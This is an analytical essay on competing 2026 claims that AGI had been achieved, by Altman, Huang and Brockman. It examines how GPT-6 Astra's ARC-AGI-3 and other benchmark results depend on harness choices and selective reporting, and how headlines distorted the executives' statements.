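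| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (March) | "I think we've achieved AGI" | AI that can build a technology company worth over $1 billion | the company could close soon afterwards |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI (April) | "70-80% there" | AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | this was a personal definition, and AGI was more a "vibe" than science |

### Altman's "spiritual" statement

Altman made his remark to Forbes for *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026), a profile dated February 3, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*. A few days after the remark, he told the magazine that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He added that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it needed a big one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge, shows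 that the profile included both the claim and its withdrawal.

Even the first version let Altman deny having claimed that OpenAI had built AGI, because a company that is "very close" to AGI hasn't built it. Calling the statement spiritual meant that no test result could refute it. The remark about breakthroughs was more informative because it implied that OpenAI had not built AGI, and perhaps that a good deal of work remained. If, for illustration, AGI needed ten independent breakthroughs, each with an 80% chance of arriving within two years, the chance of getting all ten in that time would be about 11%.

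The need for breakthroughs also fits poorly with Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, because a breakthrough is something nobody has worked out yet. Altman could reply that OpenAI knew the general approach and still had problems to solve, but that is a weaker claim than most people would have taken from his statement at the time.

The Verge's headline, that Altman "kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI", fit his first remark to Forbes but overstated the second. Later in February, at a public conversation in New Delhi, he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). This matched only the second half of his first remark to Forbes.

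Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed. He told Forbes that he didn't think "we are anywhere close" to AGI and that getting there was a technical process. "It's not about Sam or me declaring it," he said. If OpenAI declared AGI, its contract with Microsoft also required an expert panel to verify the claim.

Nadella and Altman probably disagreed more about what counts as AGI than about what the models could do. They also had different interests, since Altman was seeking money from investors including Nvidia and Amazon, while Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI.

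Nadella had also favoured an economic test. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* reports that he pointed to growth of about 2% in developed countries as a sign that AI had not yet transformed the economy. A model could equal people at most mental tasks for years before growth figures changed, because companies take time to adopt new technology. By November 2026 Nadella was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. According to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now*, he was talking about how AI might change the economy and politics, which is not a claim that AGI exists.

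### Huang and the billion-dollar company

Huang's statement answered a specific question. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defines AGI as a system "able to essentially do your job", which he calls a "ridiculous definition perhaps". The system would have to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". Huang interrupts to ask whether the company has to be a good one, and Fridman replies that it has to be worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman then lists what the system would need to do, including innovating, finding customers, selling to them and managing a team of people and agents, and asks whether this is five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

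"I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Taken at face value, this was an extraordinary claim, because Fridman's AGI resembles Organizations, the highest of OpenAI's five levels, and OpenAI was then still working towards a research intern. As Fridman first stated it, his definition was harder to satisfy than most definitions of AGI, since few people could build such a company, although Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) calls it generous.

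Huang made the test much easier to pass. When Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company like this, Huang said it was "possible" and explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent creating a simple web service that a few billion people would each pay 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He argued that many websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce.

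This answer changed the question in several ways:

- **From value to sales.** Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion. But a company's value depends mainly on the profits that investors expect it to make later, and a business about to close has few of those.
- **From a company to an app.** Huang explained how an agent might build a product that became popular, but not how it would manage staff or keep a business growing.
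- **From achievement to possibility.** He gave no example of an agent that had built such a business. He said only that it was "not out of the question".

A single success would also be weak evidence of ability if enough agents tried. Suppose 100,000 agents each launched an app, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of a billion-dollar hit. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%, even though any particular agent would almost certainly fail. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it depends on how often a model succeeds, so one lucky run would hardly change it.

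Huang thought an app made by AI agents might become an instant hit and fade after a couple of months, but he said "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent." Fridman had originally asked whether AI could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. By that test, Huang's answer implied that AGI had not arrived.

Huang's next remarks were also hard to reconcile with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. He predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers, and he distinguished the purpose of a job from the tasks it involves. For example, he said that computer vision became superhuman at reading radiology scans around 2020, but that the number of radiologists grew because hospitals could examine more patients. His argument assumes that people will continue to do valuable parts of the work. If AI outperformed engineers at those parts too, Nvidia would have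 much less reason to hire more of them.

Huang had used a different criterion in 2023. According to Find a Way, he told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI was software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and that he expected it within five years. He would have had a stronger case in 2026 if he had kept that definition, because he could have cited test results instead of a hypothetical app. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had already beaten the human average in mathematics and visual puzzles, though people would still have disputed which tests to include.

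When Huang said "we've achieved AGI," he was assessing other companies' technology. Nvidia designs the chips and computing systems on which other companies train and run their models, and the discussion was about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that Nvidia had not made. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, mentions that OpenAI had brought the OpenClaw team in-house. Huang was not necessarily more neutral than Altman, because those companies buy Nvidia's chips and have a reason to buy more computing power if they believe that agents can found billion-dollar companies.

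Earlier in the same podcast, Huang said he prepared people for his decisions by using his keynote speeches to shape the "belief system" of Nvidia's partners and employees, sometimes for years before a product was ready. This is a reason to treat his public predictions partly as salesmanship, though it does not prove he was trying to shape beliefs when he answered Fridman, whose question he had not chosen. His answer involved no test or outside judge, and he risked little by being wrong.

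Fridman warned Huang that the statement would get many people excited. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* put "I Think We've Achieved AGI" in its headline and mentioned the short-lived app only in the article. The headline also left out that Huang was responding to someone else's definition and had ruled out agents building a company like his own. Huang made a second declaration in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

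### What Brockman's 70 to 80% could measure

Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman shortly afterwards whether he agreed with Huang. Brockman replied that people define AGI differently and that many would say it already existed. He added that if someone had shown him the current models five years earlier, he would have said they were what OpenAI had been talking about. But he called them "very jagged" because they were superhuman at writing code yet still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do. When Kantrowitz concluded that OpenAI wasn't there yet, Brockman said, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

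He didn't explain what the percentage measured. It might have been any of these:

| Possible meaning | What 75% would imply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | AI can do three quarters of the tasks people do on a computer | the remaining quarter may be the hardest or take the most time |
| Share of abilities | AI matches people on 7 or 8 of 10 faculties | one serious weakness might be enough to rule out AGI |
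| Share of the time needed | after about 10 years of work, OpenAI has about 3 to go | assumes a known finishing date |
| Personal conviction | Brockman is 75% persuaded that current models are AGI | describes his opinion, not a stage of progress |

The last reading sounds odd but fits his wording, since he said "I'm" rather than "we're" and was answering a question about whether he agreed with someone.

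The share of tasks is a more natural reading. In the same interview, Brockman said that models released around December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. But counting tasks can be misleading because some take much longer than others. If an eight-hour working day consists of eight 15-minute tasks and two three-hour tasks, a model that can do just the short ones can do 80% of the tasks but only a quarter of the day's work.

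Brockman then predicted that within a couple of years AI would still be uneven, but that its "floor" would have risen so far that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. An average doesn't fit this definition of AGI either, because progress depends on the weakest abilities. A model could improve enormously at programming, where it was already superhuman, without getting any closer to AGI.

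One explanation Brockman offered for the unevenness was that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks whose results it could measure, such as mathematics and programming. Poems are much harder to grade, so models had learned less from practice at writing them. He expected AI to help by grading more open-ended work against written standards. If he was right, the missing 20 or 30% contained a disproportionate share of tasks that are hard to score, so progress on it could be slower than past progress suggested, and harder to verify.

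In the same interview, Brockman also used AGI more loosely, to describe a product. He said that OpenAI's planned "superapp", which would combine chat, coding and web browsing, would let people experience "the power of AGI", and that chat would become "your personal AGI". He expected to release the complete app within months, but allowed a couple of years for AGI itself.

The headline of *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) presented Brockman's personal estimate as OpenAI's position and also cited a cognitive scientist's view that AGI was nowhere close. Brockman had been more tentative. He described deciding where AGI begins as more of a "vibe" than science and said he could give only "a little bit of an uncertain answer". The headline left out his doubts, and a figure like "70-80%" without them suggests a measurement.

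In May Brockman testified in the trial between Musk and OpenAI and again put progress toward AGI at 80%, Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. He described the remaining gap differently than he had in April, when he emphasized basic tasks that the models could not do reliably. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (techyes, 2026) reports that he now called the models smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and said society was still working out how to integrate them. A company could close the gap he described in May by connecting an existing model to more software and data, while the April gap required a better model.

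His estimate hardly changed between the two occasions, although OpenAI and Microsoft had ended the AGI clause in the meantime. This is slight evidence that the clause had not been keeping his estimate low, but both figures are too vague to establish that. Testifying under oath did not make the number much more reliable, since nobody could prove that a different figure was correct. His stake in OpenAI, which Newsday (2026) put at nearly $30 billion, gave him a large financial interest in the company's success. A figure below 100% also suited OpenAI because it had more models to sell. In the April interview he promoted one of them, code-named Spud, as the result of about two years of research.

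### Calling AGI a poor term

Altman had played down the term "AGI" for much of 2025. At a conference held by the software company Snowflake in June, he said that what counts as AGI mostly "doesn't matter" because people define it differently, and even "the same person often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025). When CNBC asked in August whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025, in a copy of CNBC's article).

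Altman's complaint about the term is reasonable, and Huang's changing definitions illustrate it, but it did not answer CNBC's question. Altman could have chosen a definition and said whether GPT-5 was closer to meeting it than earlier models were. He was more informative when he told reporters the same month that GPT-5 lacked continual learning, because that gave people a specific ability to look for in later models.

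Fortune (2025) described Altman's CNBC remark as part of an industry shift from AGI predictions towards pragmatism. But about six months later, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI.

In another interview, quoted by Windows Central, Altman proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and move on to superintelligence. He said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had defined it in 2018. He suggested calling a system superintelligent if it could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or leader of a large laboratory. Fridman's test for AGI also involves running a company, but Altman's standard for superintelligence is much higher.

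Leaders at Anthropic had similar doubts about the term. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC in January 2026 that AI had already passed human ability "by some definitions". Her main example was programming. She said Anthropic's model Claude could match many professional engineers at it, but still couldn't do many things people can. Skill at programming alone would not make Claude a Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale. Programming was also a convenient example for Anthropic, which sells Claude as a coding tool.

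Amodei concluded that the idea of AGI was "maybe not wrong, but just outdated", according to Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*. Unlike that headline, Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) left out her uncertainty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also dislikes the term "AGI" and uses "powerful AI" instead. SmarterX describes this as systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and Amodei had said it could arrive by 2027. This is more useful than only rejecting the term, because it gives listeners a demanding standard and a date to judge him by.

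In January 2026 he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the subject in a session called "The Day After AGI" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. SmarterX noted that the two did not mean exactly the same thing by AGI. Fortune (2026) found that views at the meeting clearly differed on how close existing models were to human intelligence.

Hassabis and his colleague Shane Legg had both set stricter standards than Huang, and neither considered existing models to be AGI. Their caution carries more weight because Google sells models that compete with OpenAI's and could have gained publicity by declaring Gemini to be AGI.

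## GPT-6 Astra and the announcement of an "AGI era"

In May 2026, Greg Brockman put progress towards AGI at 80%. By September 3, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer included the AGI clause. That day, while introducing GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI. He presented this as his personal view, and OpenAI did not repeat it in its written announcement.

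### The launch page and the press briefing

On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world, where "aligned" means the model does what people intend. It says Astra leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. It also reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The page does not call Astra AGI. OpenAI's official account also left the term out of its launch posts, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

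At the press briefing, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a phrase Siegler took from The New Stack's report, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman was less definite before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're into the AGI era now" but could not say whether the era began with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

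These remarks sound alike, but they make different claims:

| Brockman's remark | What it claims | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I do think we're there" | AGI exists | a definition of AGI that OpenAI's models fail |
| people may later decide that AGI arrived with "this model" | how people will date AGI in a few years | what people think in a few years |
| one of three successive models will "cross most people's AGI threshold" | most people will soon accept a model as AGI | an opinion survey |
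| "we are now in the AGI era" | a period has begun | almost nothing, because an era has no pass mark |

Only the first remark is a level claim in the full sense, and it needs a definition of AGI. The Next Web reported that Brockman defined AGI as "systems generally smarter than humans", a phrase it wrongly attributed to OpenAI's charter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from an association that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, found that he had specified no definition, test or threshold. Even if The Next Web is right that he used this definition, "generally smarter" doesn't specify which people the system must outperform or at which tasks.

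In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, an ability Altman had said GPT-5 lacked. Brockman replied that it was a detail whether a model stores memories in its internal settings or writes them on a "scratchpad". To him, the important question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. On this view, a model that never changes after its release could still be AGI if its notes were good enough.

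### Altman's "irrelevant marketing term"

Days before the launch, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, covered Astra and how close OpenAI was to AGI.

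Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Altman still used the term at a preview for important customers. He said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Calling a product "AGI-like" gives it some of the prestige of AGI without claiming that it is AGI. The prediction about invention was more useful because outsiders could check it by looking for inventions.

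Within about a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, dismissed the term "AGI" and its president, Brockman, used it to introduce a product. If Altman was right that AGI is a marketing term, the two positions are compatible, because Brockman was speaking at a marketing event, but the announcement then gives little information about the model.

### How a personal view became a company's declaration

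Many readers would probably have seen Brockman's opinion presented as a statement by OpenAI. Fried reported that Brockman was speaking for himself, but the headline on Fried's article attributes "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. The full headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) also describes the company as announcing the start of the AGI era.

Other reports named Brockman but left out his doubts when introducing his claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) begins by stating that he told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. A few lines later, it quotes him leaving the question "up to the reader to decide for themselves". A later Next Web article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, begins, "OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score." That sentence attributes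 Brockman's claim to OpenAI and presents the score as the criterion for AGI. Brockman did promote the score, but he is not known to have made it his test for AGI.

Some outlets distinguished OpenAI's official position from its president's personal view. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI" and that its president personally thought "we're there". NDTV noted that the official documentation did not formally declare AGI.

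OpenAI shares some of the blame for the inaccurate headlines. Brockman, its president, was speaking at the company's own briefing about its new product, so a journalist could reasonably assume that OpenAI was content for the public to hear the claim. This also suited OpenAI, which got headlines about AGI without having to defend a written declaration. Siegler predicted that day that every headline would be the "AGI era" quote.

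### How ARC-AGI-3 works

OpenAI's most prominent evidence of general ability was the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzles on which o3 did well in 2024. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few buttons, and must find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and a game whose first level takes five moves may need fifty for the sixth, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

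*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, describes games in which a player has to explore, build a mental model of how the game works, infer the goal, and plan a route to it. The games assume no specialist knowledge, so a model cannot succeed just by having been trained on a lot of text.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this standard, so a model that finds the solution by chance after hundreds of tries scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules.

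TechRepublic compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 48% for the average human tester. The 48% is OpenAI's own estimate, from *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The average can be this low even though ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it, and an individual tester may give up on several games or take far more moves than the median. The standard also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

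### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published two main results for Astra on launch day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model playing ARC Prize's semi-private games. The scores differed because the model ran in different harnesses, which differed mainly in what they let it remember.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

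OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the deletions with "compaction", in which the model summarizes a long session and continues from the summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. A second harness, the "provider adapter", keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

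| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
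| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score, which was at least 96.7% at every setting. The standard harness did not keep Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, and scores with it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Every run with the standard harness cost more than the matching run with the adapter, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the lower scores.

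Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The adapter makes a comparison between Astra and a person fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. It does not give the model a calculator or a program that solves the games. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, and Astra fell well short of that.

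Speaking about memory, Brockman told Stratechery that writing things down on a scratchpad "goes unreasonably far". In the standard harness, Astra could write whatever it liked on a scratchpad, yet its best score was more than a third lower than with the adapter. It evidently did not write down everything it needed. Neither harness tests whether a model can still play a game a week after mastering it.

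### An uneven comparison on the launch page

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. The other two scores come from the standard harness, so the table overstates Astra's lead. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice Opus 5's score and eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's. This was still a large advance for one generation of models.

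Opus 5 scored 30.16% under standard conditions, but other companies have reported much higher scores for the same model with a harness. In August, before Astra's launch, Nvidia reported 100% after adding a lasting memory and a supervisor, a second program that watched for signs that the model was stuck in a loop and prompted it to try something else. After the launch, Strands Agents, the maker of another harness, reported 99.95%.

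Within hours of Nvidia's announcement, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that a perfect score on the public demonstration games is not a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, 新智元 reported. Developers can study the public games and adjust their software to them. ARC Prize itself ran Astra on semi-private games, so Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence than Nvidia's 100%. But anyone who treats a near-perfect score as the mark of AGI still has to explain why Opus 5 in a good harness would not be nearly as close to AGI as Astra.

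### What the games show about Astra

ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had predicted that this kind of efficiency would continue to distinguish people from AI, and that even a model able to finish the games would need much more trial and error than people.

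Astra's notes suggest how it avoided this. It reduced each game to a short list of rules and recorded its plans in its own notation, listing which parts to extend or retract and in what order. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The notes are good evidence that Astra was working out how the games functioned and not just pressing buttons by trial and error.

Astra was efficient in its moves but expensive, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers the equivalent of about $17.78 per completed game, so the same sum would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games.

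ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, The Next Web reported. ARC Prize had warned when it introduced the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike much of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part of that definition within one family of games, but the result does not show that it can acquire every skill a human can.

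### Computer work and the missing GDPval score

The charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, so tests of office and software tasks are more relevant to it than puzzle games. OpenAI's launch table includes several:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
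| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra leads on the first four tests, but its lead over Anthropic reaches ten points only on AutomationBench. It ranked behind three Anthropic models on the combined index. If AGI were judged by a broad average of test scores, Anthropic would have had a better claim to it than OpenAI on the day of the launch.

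Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 does not show that it matches human performance, even though people completed about 72% of the tasks on the original OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, and OpenAI reports a "partial score", which gives credit for unfinished work. An assistant that completes nine of ten steps in a tax return might earn most of the credit even though its user cannot file the return.

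The AutomationBench result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "we're there". Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but earned less than half the marks. Most employees might do worse, but OpenAI gives no human score for the test, so the result cannot show whether Astra outperforms people, as the charter requires.

GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable real-world work, comes closer to testing whether a model is AGI. TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch material and called the omission odd, given that Brockman was presenting Astra as the dawn of AGI and that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. None of the launch page's tables includes GDPval.

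OpenAI may have left out this score because Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considered the test too easy to separate new models, or because it had not finished the grading. But a company that wanted to show it had met its charter's definition would have had strong reason to publish this score first. The omission suggests that OpenAI was not trying to make that case, which fits the lack of any AGI claim on the page.

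A high GDPval score would not have settled whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition either, because the definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people at *most* valuable work, including jobs that can't be done at a computer. But it would have reduced the uncertainty more than any of the test results OpenAI published.

### Comparison with other proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test among them. The list shows how many different things people have meant by the term:

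- conversation, as in Turing's imitation game
- creation, as in the Lovelace Test, which asks for a work that the system's designers cannot explain by its design
- employment, as in the Nilsson test
- physical skill, as in the Coffee Test
- learning, as in tests that generate an endless supply of new environments

For the first two, the AGI Society had no results from Astra and could only cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Overall, it concluded that Astra's published results cover several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

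It also drew attention to a problem that had not arisen with earlier claims, which was that a developer's claim might rest partly on models it had not released. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it will be impressive evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but only the formalization and verification will be evidence about Astra. Brockman's "we're there" could refer to everything OpenAI had built, including models the public could not use, whereas "It might be about this model" could refer only to Astra.

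Such a combination of models might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but the public would see only part of what it had to judge.

### What the critics said

Gary Marcus replied within hours when Jensen Huang declared AGI on September 6. Marcus had also rejected the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were AGI. This time he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the statement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also pointed to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

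Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if people did not find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He did not give an example, but his prediction was reasonable because earlier models had failed at simple problems. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

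Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized both of OpenAI's definitions in the same article. She argued that the charter's definition makes general intelligence depend on what labour markets reward, and so leaves out much of what people value, such as care and ethical judgement. The other definition, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at what, or with which tools, she said. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it against.

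Her argument shows that the claim is unsupported, not that it is false, because without a stable definition nobody can establish that Astra falls short of AGI either. Her argument is stronger against Huang, who presented the claim as fact, than against Brockman, who called the concept fuzzy and said he was giving his own view.

### The case that Brockman was right

A good defence of Brockman begins with Astra's scores on ARC Prize's benchmarks, which are designed to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. Astra scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.0% on the second and, with the adapter, 99.9% on the third. Each time models approached the top score on one version, ARC Prize made a harder one. That is a sensible way to direct research, but someone who denies that a system is AGI because it has not yet passed the next test can keep denying it indefinitely.

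Forrester, a research and advisory firm, made a similar complaint about Marcus. It argued that he had helped to develop one definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which describe something closer to superintelligence. If Forrester is right about the tasks, a system could be as capable as an ordinary person at everything and still not complete the required eight of the ten. Whether or not Forrester is right, Marcus is correct that Huang gave no definition.

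Astra can also do a wider range of tasks than any system envisioned when AGI was first defined, and few people could do half of the tasks described here. OpenAI reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a city scene in a game engine, animate a car transmission and draft a tax return from a wage statement, using ordinary software through the screen. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. It also improved a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

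Brockman's account of what had been missing also supports the defence. In May he had said that the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". He told Stratechery that for two years each piece of software had needed its own connector before an AI could use it, and that many programs could not have one. He called a model that works with the screen, keyboard and mouse "almost this universal connector". If the last 20% was this connection to the world, Astra supplied much of it.

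It is less clear that Astra met the standard he set in April, when he defined AGI by a rising "floor" and complained that models still struggled with some very basic tasks. Nearly all of OpenAI's launch scores are averages, which can rise even if a model's weakest abilities do not improve. Most also measure performance on difficult work. To show that the floor had risen, OpenAI would have had to publish results on a wide range of easy tasks, including those that earlier models had failed.

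Brockman's claim is therefore reasonable if AGI means matching ordinary people across a wide range of mental tasks at a computer. Forrester's title, which includes the phrase "just barely competent", takes roughly this position. To qualify as Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, Astra would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. It may well do so, but nobody has published a comparison with skilled adults broad enough to show it. The claim remains unproved under the charter's definition, and OpenAI left out the most relevant score it could have offered.

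### Huang's "AGI has arrived"

Huang had already moved towards a new declaration before Astra came out. On Nvidia's earnings call in late August, he said that for many tasks one could say AGI had been achieved, 新智元 reported. He added that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Limiting the claim to "many tasks" fits poorly with the word "general" in AGI, but he did make clear that he did not mean all tasks.

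On September 6 he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The post had passed 10 million views by the next morning. He had made a similar statement in March, based on Lex Fridman's definition of AGI and a hypothetical billion-dollar app. This time he named a real model but did not define AGI.

The post also contained a confusing number. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips with "NVLink72", the technology that joins 72 of them in one rack. The Next Web pointed out that this could mean either of two things:

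| Reading | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 racks of 72 chips | 100,000 | 7.2 million |
| 100,000 chips arranged in racks of 72 | about 1,400 | 100,000 |

The first reading would imply a training cluster far larger than any ever described. Nvidia had not clarified the figure when The Next Web published its article, but OpenAI had effectively done so three days before the post, when it told reporters that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas, so the second reading is correct. Under either reading, the figure is not evidence of AGI, because it measures the resources used to train the model rather than its capabilities.

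Huang added that 400,000 more GPUs were "coming online next", which means sales for Nvidia. The company had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller is chief executive of Crusoe, which built the data centre in Abilene where OpenAI trained Astra. The most unqualified declaration of AGI so far came from a chip supplier talking to a data centre builder, neither of whom had tested the model or stood to lose much by being wrong.

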